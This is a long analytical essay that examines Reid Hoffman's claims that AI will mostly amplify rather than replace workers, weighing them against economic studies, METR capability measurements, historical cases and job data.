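# Reid Hoffman on AI, work and the economic future

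## Who Reid Hoffman is and what he says about AI and work

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn, the professional network, and was an early funder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since late 2022 he has argued in talks, essays and two books that artificial intelligence (AI) will mostly make workers more capable. More precisely, he claims that AI will change most jobs and end some, but that people will usually work with AI.

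"The transition is going to be painful," Hoffman told Goldman (2025) in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, and he said the same of every earlier technology that spread through the whole economy. But he disputes the forecast that AI will replace workers wholesale.

### His roles and his stakes

LinkedIn opened in 2003, and in 2016 Microsoft agreed to buy it for $26.2 billion. Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in March 2017 and is now about to leave it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’* that he would rather be a founder than a governance person. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, found the departure in the proxy statement that Microsoft's shareholders receive before they elect directors. The election is on December 8, 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人*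 (2026), so Hoffman still has his seat in the first week of December.

Hoffman was among OpenAI's first donors when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. He confirmed to Goldman that a donor gets a tax deduction but no shares. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, he led its first investment round and joined the board. He resigned in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his other AI interests. His nonprofit foundation owns the OpenAI shares, and a spokesperson told Goldman that any gain on them will fund his philanthropy. He is also an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of the Claude models. Lichtenberg reports both stakes, as does *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, a page from Masters of Scale, the podcast company that carries Hoffman's own show.

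Hoffman has been a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock since 2009. By May 2023 he and the firm had invested in at least 37 AI companies. That August he said he would not be a general partner in Greylock's coming funds but would stay on as a venture partner, a lighter role.

Hoffman has also co-founded two AI companies. He started Inflection AI in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and it built a conversational assistant called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired Suleyman and most of the 70 or so staff, in a deal that press reports valued at $650 million. Hoffman was on Microsoft's board at the time. Inflection now sells AI to businesses. Hoffman launched the second company, Manas AI, in January 2025 with the cancer researcher Siddhartha Mukherjee to look for new drugs. Lichtenberg reports that Hoffman has now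 decided to go "all in" on it.

### The conflict of interest

Critics argue that a man with these holdings gains when companies buy AI and voters tolerate it, and that Hoffman's forecast that AI will help workers encourages both. Their case does not require him to be insincere. In December 2022, he told a conference that AI would amplify workers. Koterbski (2022) reports in *LinkedIn founder and VC Reid Hoffman says ‘human amplification’ via A.I* that he said at the same event that Inflection saw itself as a "co-pilot" to professionals and not as a replacement for them, so his forecast for the economy also described his product. After setting out Hoffman's opinions on OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors, Lichtenberg remarks that he has a vested interest in every one of them.

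Hoffman lists his roles in the introduction to his book *Superagency*, which Griscom reprinted in *What Could Possibly Go Right?* on the day of publication. He grants that some readers will think these roles disqualify him, and that such readers may take his optimism for hype and his idealism for a way of making money. He answers that he invests in AI because he thinks it can do people great good, and that watching its progress at first hand has strengthened his commitment. He adds that wanting the technology to succeed gives him a reason to stay alert to its dangers.

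This is a decent answer to the charge of bad faith, but a weaker one to the charge of bias. Someone who invested out of honest conviction still has more to lose by changing his mind than someone who never invested, and a career spent in successful technology companies is an odd sample for judging how technology affects people in general. Hoffman partly concedes this in the same introduction, writing that the good outcomes he took part in have inevitably shaped his perspective. He and his co-author also observe that groups are adept at "rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good", though they are discussing rival companies and countries there, not investors.

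But people with the same financial interest can make different forecasts. Hoffman (2026) notes in *AI for All Americans* that technology leaders have been warning of massive job loss within a few years, and they too have AI to sell. An investor can profit as easily from the story that AI replaces labor as from the story that it assists labor, since a customer who saves a salary will pay well for the software. Hoffman's conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to check his forecasts against evidence that other people have gathered, but not to assume they are wrong.

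### The talk, the books and the essay

Hoffman was optimistic about AI in print well before ChatGPT. *Writing*, his dated list of publications, includes a March 2019 piece called "What Could Possibly Go Right?", a phrase he later reused as a subtitle. He makes his argument about work mainly in four later statements.

The earliest is the December 2022 talk at a Fortune magazine conference in San Francisco, where he said that workers from software engineers to doctors could expect to benefit from "human amplification" within five years. *Impromptu* followed in March 2023. He wrote it with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, which he had had access to since the previous summer. He told Fortune (2023) that he wanted to show what he meant by amplification as well as describe it.

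In January 2025, Hoffman and the technology journalist Greg Beato published *Superagency*, which argues for getting AI into the hands of billions of people and correcting course along the way. They call this "iterative deployment", a term borrowed from OpenAI. In 2026 Hoffman published essays on what employers owe their workers and on AI expert advisers for everyone, followed on September 16 by "AI for All Americans" in his newsletter. In it he says the United States should pursue a "dual mandate" of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI, while keeping the public safe, and he proposes terms on which ordinary people would share in the gains.

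In 2022 Hoffman predicted a decade in which AI would spread across industries without reducing the number of jobs. He has not withdrawn that forecast, but he now gives more attention to the people for whom it might prove wrong. In the 2026 essay he complains that people who want AI built as fast as possible offer little to "a worker displaced in 2027" or to new graduates in an unforgiving economy.

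### Amplification, agency and superagency

Hoffman told Fortune that AI is more "amplification intelligence" than artificial intelligence. He means that AI increases what a person can do while the person still directs the work. As an example, he said in 2022 that amplification "doesn't put graphic designers out of business" but becomes the tool through which they do everything.

Soon after *Impromptu* appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hoffman whether demand for lawyers in the United States would rise or fall over the next five to ten years. Hoffman thought it would rise, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI (Ep. 183)*, because amplification would bring more disputes over who owns what, more risk to manage and more detailed contracts. If each lawyer can do more, the country will need as many lawyers as before only if it also wants more legal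 work, which Hoffman expects. He also urges everyone who works with information to use AI so that colleagues who already use it do not outperform them, eWeek reports. Amplification can therefore hurt workers even when no machine takes over their jobs, because they may lose out to people with better tools.

The central word of *Superagency* is agency, which Hoffman and Beato define in the introduction as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". They hold that every major technology changes it, usually taking some away and giving back more. Hoffman gave Goldman the example of the car, which took away some of people's freedom to ride a horse down the street but let them travel much further. He is counting the net result, which is easy to judge for a horse owner who bought a car. It is harder to judge when the loss and the gain fall on different people, such as coachmen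 and car owners.

Superagency is the state in which many people gain agency from a technology at once, so that each benefits from the others' gains as well as their own. In an interview on PBS, the American public broadcaster, Hoffman gave the example of a car, which lets you go further and faster and, when a doctor has one, lets the doctor come to visit you.

Superagency therefore needs wide access. Hoffman expects this to happen naturally, though he allows that there will be "unevenness". He likes to point out that Bill Gates and an Uber driver carry the same smartphone. That comparison covers access to the tool, but not who owns the company that makes it or whether the driver still has passengers.

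Hoffman and Beato see a further difficulty with the car analogy. The cars in these examples need a driver, but AI developers are building agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human involvement. They ask what happens to human agency if such systems become capable of "replacing us entirely". They answer that people should quickly take an active part in shaping how the technology develops, but they give no reason to think that replacement won't happen.

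### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Arguments about AI and work often go wrong because people use "job" for several things. A receptionist at a dental practice answers the phone, books appointments and calms nervous patients. Each of these is a task, and her job is the bundle of tasks the practice pays her to do. Her occupation is receptionist, which she shares with everyone else who does that kind of work.

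Suppose the practice buys software that finds free appointments while the receptionist talks to a patient, so she can book them faster. This is augmentation, in which technology makes a worker more productive at a job the worker still does. Now suppose an AI system takes the calls and makes the bookings without her. This is automation, in which technology does a task that a worker did before. She may well keep her job, because the patients at the desk still need someone. But a practice with three receptionists might find that it needs only two, which would eliminate one job even though AI automated only some of its tasks and the occupation continues. Augmentation can have the same result if it makes the receptionists fast enough that two can do the work of three.

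Hoffman's statements apply to different levels of this scheme. When he says that AI won't put graphic designers out of business, he is talking about an occupation, and he could be right even if a third of today's designers had to find other work. When he says that the number of jobs will not fall, he is talking about the whole economy, where gains in one occupation can offset losses in another. The history in *Superagency* shows that outcomes can differ between these levels. Hoffman and Beato recall that in 1961 *Time* magazine reported labor experts' fears that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", and they reply that American unemployment is lower today than it was then. Yet they also mention that the numbers of bakers, meatcutters and autoworkers dwindled in those years, which a meatcutter in 1961 had good reason to care about more than the national unemployment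 rate.

### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

In a January 2025 talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the journal of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, Hoffman sorted opinion about AI into four camps. Doomers think AI threatens human existence and want to stop it. Gloomers think job loss and human displacement are inevitable. Zoomers want to go ahead at full speed. Bloomers, including Hoffman himself, are optimists who favor moving forward but slowing down at times.

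The labels are not neutral, since Hoffman drew up the list and gave himself the sensible position. They still help show that his disagreement about work is with the gloomer. Both expect AI to arrive without society collectively choosing it. Hoffman told Goldman that he has never seen a society decide together how much disruption to accept. In his account, people build products, other people adopt them, and the technology arrives. But he rejects the gloomer's conclusion that the jobs will therefore be lost. "You get to the good future by steering toward it," he said in a Guardian interview that eWeek quotes.

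He applies the same reasoning to the present. Lichtenberg reports that in June 2026 Hoffman blamed young Americans' trouble finding first jobs mostly on over-hiring during the pandemic, disappointment with remote work and businesses being too unsure of the world to plan. In the same conversation, he said that AI can do many amazing things by itself but "is not complete", and that people can add a great deal that matters. A gloomer could agree that all of this is true in 2026 and still question how long it will remain so.

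## What a copilot is, and whether it can cost jobs

A copilot is an AI system that works alongside a person who sets the goal, judges the result and is responsible for it. Hoffman's reply to the gloomer depends on people using AI this way. In *Impromptu*, Hoffman (2023) writes that GPT-4 is "a less powerful tool" when it does all the work with no human oversight. He thinks it becomes far more powerful when someone treats it as "a co-pilot or a collaborative partner", because this combines the machine's speed and reach with the person's creativity, judgment and guidance.

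He does not think the technology guarantees this. "Of course, this way of thinking isn't a given," he writes. "It's a choice." *Impromptu* addresses the reader as the one who chooses, which is reasonable for a novelist or a small business owner, but a clerk at an insurance company uses the software the company buys, in the way the company wants.

Hoffman predicted that within a few years the copilot would be "somewhere between useful and essential" to most professionals and many other workers. That range is so broad that only a useless tool could have proved him wrong. For programmers, the prediction already looks cautious. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind in October 2026. But Hoffman's prediction leaves open whether employers will need as many workers.

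In 2023, Hoffman advised treating GPT-4 like an undergraduate research assistant who is fast and always available but shallow on any given subject and sometimes wrong. He warned that, unlike a human assistant, GPT-4 gave no sign of being unsure. He was happy to give it research and first drafts, but he was not ready to let it answer emails asking him for decisions and introductions, and he thought "automated investment decision" was a stretch. This is a sensible division of labor for Hoffman, but some undergraduates have jobs doing the work he would give to GPT-4.

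### When the AI works alone

Agents fit the definition less well. In 2025 Hoffman told Time that they would multiply every quarter until no professional worked without a set of them, just as none now works without a phone or computer. He would not be surprised if a company of 1,000 people ran 2,000 or 3,000 "agent functions", or more. Some would help individual employees, some would serve teams and departments, and some would deal with the outside world.

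These numbers don't show how many people the company would need, because an agent function is not a worker. Hoffman simply assumes the 1,000 people stay, but one of his own examples makes that look optimistic. He says customer service is an early use of agents that will grow very fast. When customers want to talk to the company, an agent answers them instead of an employee.

Two years earlier he had been warier. On Conversations with Tyler he said of copilots that "we should just do it", but called autonomy "one of the lines that we have to cross carefully". He worried mainly about bots that nobody owns and programs that rewrite themselves unobserved, and he wanted some person to be accountable for every AI. A company's agents can meet that condition, since the company owns them. But GPT-4 was a copilot because a person worked with it and judged its output, and that is a much stronger safeguard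 than an owner who answers for a system afterwards.

*Superagency* avoids this problem in a passage that Time quotes. Hoffman and Beato say that you might work closely with an AI to learn a language but let it manage your home's energy use by itself. In both cases, they argue, the AI increases your agency because it helps you act toward "outcomes you desire".

This seems right for the householder, who wanted lower bills and never wanted to spend her evenings watching electricity prices. But if an employer wants invoices processed more cheaply and an agent processes them unattended, by the same reasoning the employer's agency has grown. The accounts clerk has gained no agency, and if she loses her job she has fewer choices than before. Under this definition, whoever sets the goal gains agency, and at work that is often someone other than the person who used to do the task.

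Time asked Hoffman how workers could get a say in how AI is used at work. He told them to start using the tools and to have "good, honest conversations" with management about what they want AI to do and not do. He also warned that using AI to monitor employees' productivity would probably create bad corporate cultures. This is decent advice, especially for managers. But managers can fire workers, and Hoffman did not propose anything that would let workers refuse uses of AI they oppose.

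### The four premises

So the definition of a copilot won't by itself show that people keep their jobs. Put together from Hoffman's various statements, the argument needs four premises:

1. A person with AI does better work than AI alone.
2. Workers who use AI outcompete workers who do not.
3. When AI makes work cheaper, customers buy enough more of it to keep people employed.
4. Firms will choose to amplify their staff instead of cutting them.

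### A person with AI against AI alone

AI assistants invented facts in 2023, so it was easy to believe that they needed a human supervisor. They have improved a great deal since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They report a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's new and harder tasks, it doubles about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours, which is more than three working days and a bigger programming job than most professors would give an undergraduate.

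A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails at half of 27-hour tasks, though, so someone has to check which ones failed. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours are those of a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, not someone who already knows it. The horizons are also less certain than the rate at which they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis varied, but that a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

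Work inside companies may be harder still for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their own use of AI. The estimated length of tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

The models are also weaker at judgment, which is what Hoffman thinks people add. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer.

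Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, describes something close to Hoffman's picture. Google found that some parts of AI research were being automated "but humans remain involved", and that the research as a whole had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that within two months the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements can be true if people steer most of the changes while AI speeds each one up. But the 88% share may well fall.

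*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which the model ran unattended for 11 hours to find out why a large program was slow. People then reviewed its proposals, shipped two and rejected four. The run cut the time the program took to prepare long sessions by about 40%. The reviewers were clearly needed, since most of the proposals were not good enough to use. People also set the goal and judged the result, as Hoffman's definition requires, but the model worked without them for the 11 hours in between.

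Controlled experiments give Hoffman less support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 of them and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together helped where people alone had been better than the AI, and hurt where the AI had been better. The teams tended to lose on decision tasks and gain on content creation. These experiments predate today's agents, so the average may have changed, but the pattern is a problem for any argument that rests on human judgment. A person improves the result only while they are good enough at the task to know when the AI is wrong. If models keep improving, people will lose that ability at one task after another, probably soonest where answers are easy to check.

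Hoffman has another reason to expect work for people. He pointed out on Conversations with Tyler that AI plays chess better than any human, yet nobody watches AIs play each other and more people than ever watch humans. That's true, but chess audiences want to watch a person, and someone who needs 4,000 contracts checked for a bad clause probably doesn't care whether a person does it.

AI may also reduce the number of people needed for work it can't do alone. Even if 88% of code changes need someone to steer them, one engineer might steer the changes that used to take five.

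### Workers who use AI against workers who do not

Hoffman's claim that AI gives its users an advantage is better supported. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The workers could edit or ignore the suggestions, so the assistant was a copilot in Hoffman's sense. Because the company introduced it in stages, the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it.

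Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains went mostly to newer and less skilled workers; a 2023 version of the paper reported a 34% gain for this group. People with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as people with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most experienced and skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Hoffman had written that GPT-4 was "equally useful to beginners, experts, and everyone in between", but the assistant at this company, which used an earlier model, helped beginners more than experts.

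This makes the competition between workers stranger than Hoffman suggests. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and it spread some of their habits to everyone else. A beginner with the tool can therefore catch up with a veteran, which is good for the beginner but may weaken the veteran's case for higher pay.

The quality of the tool also matters. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A worker can therefore follow Hoffman's advice and still lose out to someone whose employer pays for a better model.

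None of this settles how many workers an employer needs. If each support agent resolves 15% more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same, the work takes about 13% fewer hours. Whether agents keep those hours depends on someone finding more work for them.

### Sales, lawyers and the price of work

Hoffman gives opposite answers to this question for two professions. In *Impromptu*, a book about AI amplifying human abilities, he writes that AI will make junior salespeople who call and email strangers all day more effective, but that this will probably reduce employment, "because buyers only have so much money". He expects the whole sales profession to shrink, while the remaining sellers produce more and are likely to earn more. He thinks society gains anyway, since bad sales calls waste everyone's time.

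Two months later he told Cowen that demand for American lawyers would rise over five to ten years. His views are consistent because the two professions face different demand, as a simple illustration shows. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is not Hoffman's.

Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by g, and competition cuts prices to 1/g of what they were. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises purchases by about 0.5%. If e stays the same at every price, buyers will purchase g^e times as much as before. Each worker produces g times as much, so the number of workers needed is multiplied by g^e/g, or g^(e−1).

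If a copilot makes everyone in a profession of 1,000 people twice as productive (g = 2), the effect on employment depends on e. If e is 0.5, employment is multiplied by about 0.71, and the profession shrinks to about 710 people. If e is 1, employment stays the same. If e is 1.5, employment is multiplied by about 1.41, and the profession grows to about 1,410.

Hoffman's salespeople are in the first situation, because better sales calls can win customers from a rival but can't do much to increase the total amount customers have to spend.

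The result for e = 1.5 also depends on firms passing on the whole saving. Suppose output per worker doubles but prices fall by only a quarter, because firms keep much of the gain or pay it to the remaining staff. Buyers then want about 1.54 times as much work, which takes only 77% of the old workforce, whereas employment would have grown if prices had halved. If the surviving sellers earn more, as Hoffman predicts, there may therefore be fewer jobs for their colleagues.

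Hoffman expected more work for lawyers mainly because the spread of AI itself would lead to more disputes and longer contracts, rather than because legal work would get cheaper. He also agreed with Cowen that AI systems would need legal treatment. In the illustration, this means that people want more legal work at any given price. With g = 2 and e = 0.5, demand at any given price would have to rise by about 41% just to keep employment level. That could happen, partly because one side's longer contracts also create work for the other side's lawyers.

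US employment figures for lawyers fit Hoffman's forecast so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* put lawyers' jobs at about 826,000 in 2022 and 865,000 in 2024, a rise of nearly 5%. But his forecast runs to between 2028 and 2033, and the rise came before AI could work alone for hours. Hoffman also thought AI could equal or exceed clerks and paralegals at searching patents, digging through evidence and spotting problems in long contracts. Demand for paralegals could therefore fall even if demand for lawyers rises.

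### Whether firms will choose to amplify

Hoffman hopes that people will choose to use AI to amplify workers, but he also writes that companies which adopt AI sales tools aggressively "will beat any competitors that don't". Competition that fierce would limit an employer's choices. If two consulting firms' analysts all became twice as productive, one firm might keep its analysts and look for more work, while the other dismissed half of them and lowered its fees. The first firm would do well if clients wanted much more analysis, but otherwise it would be paying analysts who didn't have enough work.

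A profitable firm can afford to keep people while it finds out what they can do with the new tools, and it may regret dismissing those who knew when the software was wrong. Hoffman is right that managers can be too quick to treat a new technology as a direct substitute for the old way of working. But *Impromptu* mostly describes what good firms could do, which is not evidence of what most firms will do. In his own example of management consulting, firms amplify some people and stop needing others. He thinks consultants who can offer unconventional ideas will have more time for them, while those who only perform standard analysis "will suffer". He also asks how future partners will learn the trade if nobody hires juniors to do that analysis.

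A copilot can therefore shrink a profession without replacing any one worker outright. Say a software company gives its 40 salespeople good AI tools, and they take so much business from a rival that the rival closes its sales office. The next year, two of the 40 retire and the company leaves their posts empty because the other 38 can manage. The 38 still direct the work, and perhaps earn more for it.

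## Job losses and the transition to new work

The salespeople at the rival company now need other work. In the chapter on work in *Impromptu*, Hoffman argues that AI will create new jobs, as breakthrough technologies always have. Nobody was a web designer or a data scientist when he left college in 1990, and LinkedIn had no social media managers among its members when it opened in 2003.

Hoffman acknowledges that craftsmen lost their trade to factories and that factory workers later lost jobs to automation, and he writes that knowledge workers now face the same challenge. He expects AI to "eliminate some jobs, both blue- and white-collar", and he wants policy makers and business leaders to invest in retraining and create safety nets. He spends two sentences on these measures, then urges readers to embrace AI as people once embraced the Model T and the Apple II.

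Hoffman told Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, that he wrote *Superagency* partly because "humans are generally bad at transitions". Two months later, Sherrer (2025), in *LinkedIn’s Hoffman Thinks AI Will Become a “Co-Pilot” for Nearly Every Job*, quoted him as conceding that "obviously some job types will disappear". He wanted technological tools that help people adapt, or find other jobs that they can learn and "possibly do with AI".

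Hoffman grants that AI will destroy jobs and that the change will hurt, but he denies that the losses will add up to a lasting shortage of work. *Superagency* recalls the automation scare of 1961 and places this fear in a long line of fears about inventions. His essay *The Techno-Humanist Compass* makes the same case, listing the printing press, the power loom, the telephone, the camera and the automobile, all of which met skepticism and sometimes violence before they became ordinary. The list shows that people often fear useful inventions. But some of the people who feared the power loom, for example, were right about what it would do to them.

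### The argument from history

In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economist David Autor and colleagues traced American job titles over eight decades and found that most people now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also used patents to separate inventions that augment an occupation from those that automate it, and found that augmentation led to new work while automation slowed its creation. These findings support Hoffman's view if AI mostly amplifies workers, but the historical record can't establish that it will.

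Workers in the Industrial Revolution could wait decades to share in its gains. Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The Nobel-winning economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson write in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. A weaver who was 30 when wages stalled might not have benefited during his working life.

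Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or when other parts of the economy hire enough people. Workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains. They think AI could raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse. Hoffman agrees that good outcomes need steering, but he relies mostly on builders and users to do it, while Acemoglu and Johnson place great importance on employees' ability to bargain.

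New jobs often went to different people from those who had lost the old ones. Telephone operation was once among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national telephone network. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that changed over at different times. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service employers took on more of them. But women who were already operators when their city changed over were more likely, ten years later, to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working.

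Hoffman's claim about the jobs of the future holds up well here, but it would have been little comfort to a 35-year-old operator. AT&T also took two decades to make the change, whereas Hoffman, in the talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, predicted that AI would bring a quicker transformation than any in history. If he is right, displaced workers will have less time to retrain than those in his historical examples.

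The other difference is that AI can learn new tasks. A mechanical switch could connect calls but couldn't type letters, so a young woman who might have become an operator could become a typist. If AI creates a new kind of office work, an employer may be able to use AI for that too.

In a June 2026 podcast conversation published by Masters of Scale, the host Rana el Kaliouby asked Hoffman how companies should divide work between people and AI. He said that markets give work to whoever does it well at a low price, but he did not accept that people would hand everything over once AIs were better at everything. "We still have to have roles," he said, and he thought "we will create the markets that enable that". He predicted, without approving, that lawyers would refuse to recognize law without a lawyer. He also expected very high demand for human experiences, such as the tea ceremonies he had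 just seen in Japan.

This differs from the argument from history. Web designers found work because websites had to be designed and no machine could do it, whereas the jobs Hoffman describes here would exist because customers want a person present or because a profession can insist on one. Lawyers may well be able to insist. Accounts clerks have less power to do so, and few people would pay extra to have a person prepare an invoice.

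Autor is also an optimist, but a more guarded one. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argues that AI could let people with less training do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and engineers. He says this is a possibility, not a forecast.

### How beginners would learn

Entry-level work, the routine work through which people join and learn a profession, is the hardest case for Hoffman. In *Impromptu*, he asked GPT-4 how young consultants would learn their trade without basic analysis to practice on, and it proposed simulations of real situations, virtual coaching and mentoring programs. Hoffman liked the simulations. He noted that many young professionals already complain that they get too little practice and mentoring, and that "perhaps AI can help".

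Perhaps it can, but someone also has to pay for the training. Airline pilots learn a great deal in simulators, then spend years flying beside a captain. The airline pays for those years because it needs someone in the second seat. Consulting firms could likewise afford to train juniors because clients paid for the juniors' work, but Hoffman says firms will no longer be able to charge clients ten times an analyst's salary for routine output. Training then becomes an expense that client fees don't cover, and a firm that pays for it may lose the trained consultant to a rival that didn't.

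On the other hand, AI can make beginners better value for employers. At the customer-support company described earlier, the newest workers gained most from the assistant. An employer could reasonably respond by hiring more beginners and fewer experienced workers.

Clara Shih, who built business AI at Meta, used to tell herself that automating rote work would free customer-support staff for better tasks. She now says this has "primarily not been true". She told Newton (2026), in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, that product work which had needed researchers, designers and several kinds of engineers shrank to one or two people and a prototype. She began taking down entry-level job postings because she no longer needed to fill them. Shih has since started a nonprofit for entry-level workers.

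She is only one manager, and agents have worked less well at other companies. Newton points to a Reuters report that Meta's plan to cut as much as 60% of the company failed partly because its agents underperformed. Several executives and a labor economist on Newton's podcast also doubted that AI would eliminate jobs on a large scale.

### Amodei's warning and Hoffman's reply

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the best-known forecast of entry-level job losses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported him saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect.

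Hoffman, an investor in Amodei's company, called him about it, then gave his answer in a June interview, Masters of Scale's *Trump vs Musk, superintelligence, and the next wave of AI* (2025). "Frankly, no one knows," he said of the effect on jobs. He agreed with Amodei that AI would transform work on a massive scale, but "over, call it, a decade or three". He pointed out that spreadsheets had ended the job of writing figures into ledgers, while accountants moved on to richer work such as financial analysis and scenario planning. He expected at least "many years" of people working with AI. He thought the jobs most likely to go were those that make people act like robots, such as reading out a customer-service script.

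Some of Hoffman's response addresses a claim Amodei hadn't made. Hoffman objected that "bloodbath", the word in the Axios headline, implied "everything going away", but Amodei's figure was half of entry-level jobs. Hoffman also said that replacing his accountants with GPT-4 would be a disastrous mistake. He was right, but GPT-4 was more than two years old by then, and Amodei was talking about models that did not exist yet. Hoffman's argument from the history of accounting is stronger, though ledger clerks might have described that history differently.

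The main disagreement is about speed. If the change takes 20 years, many workers will retire before it reaches them and students can choose other careers, but neither will help much if it takes three. Hoffman conceded that people underestimate AI's impact on jobs, but he thought spreading panic was a bad way to plan a career or an economy.

Rob Atkinson, the president of the technology think tank ITIF, was more dismissive. He calculated that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal only about six weeks of normal turnover in the labor market (ITIF, 2025). But normal turnover includes everyone who leaves one job for a better one, and it doesn't include graduates who can't get a first job.

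Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei had by then begun "changing the narrative".

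### Advice to graduates

That same June, Hoffman (2025), in the op-ed *Move fast and make things*, advised new graduates to "AI-optimize" their careers rather than try to make them AI-proof. Fore (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says consoling Gen Z in the AI bloodbath is like*, quotes him recommending "six-month experiments" instead of five-year plans, since one person with AI can now write code, test marketing campaigns and design products. He admitted that first jobs were getting harder to find, but said it had "never been easier to create a first opportunity". He also told young people to look after their friendships and networks.

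Hoffman told students in a video reported by Fortune (2025) that they were "generation AI" and that knowing the tools made them "enormously attractive" to employers. Knowing the tools may help a graduate compete with a 50-year-old who avoids AI, but it does little against classmates who have the same tools. Hoffman accepted that the competition would be intense. A six-month experiment is also much easier for someone whose parents can pay the rent.

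By the spring of 2026, graduates were booing speeches about AI. *What AI anxiety should teach Stanford entrepreneurs* (2026), a Stanford Daily opinion piece that does not name Hoffman, defends them. It accepts that advice to learn the tools and find an edge is partly sound, but calls it "career fatalism" because it tells students to prepare for a future that nobody is inviting them to shape. Hoffman thought the booing was a mistake, and told el Kaliouby that graduates should arrive at companies offering to make the business AI-native. The charge of fatalism is awkward for him, though, because in *Superagency*, which he co-wrote, he defines agency partly as influence over one's own life, and adapting quickly to other people's decisions is a rather weak form of such influence.

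### What the job figures can show

Hoffman told el Kaliouby that the weak market for entry-level jobs was "not really because of AI", though he allowed that AI might explain some of it. The best-known evidence against this view is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. The paper uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare age groups in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the November 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

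The job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The economists found no similar drop where people use it to augment their work. This supports Hoffman's distinction between automation and augmentation but undermines his hope that augmentation will prevail. It is also the opposite of what happened with the telephone operators, because this time the newcomers are the ones who suffer.

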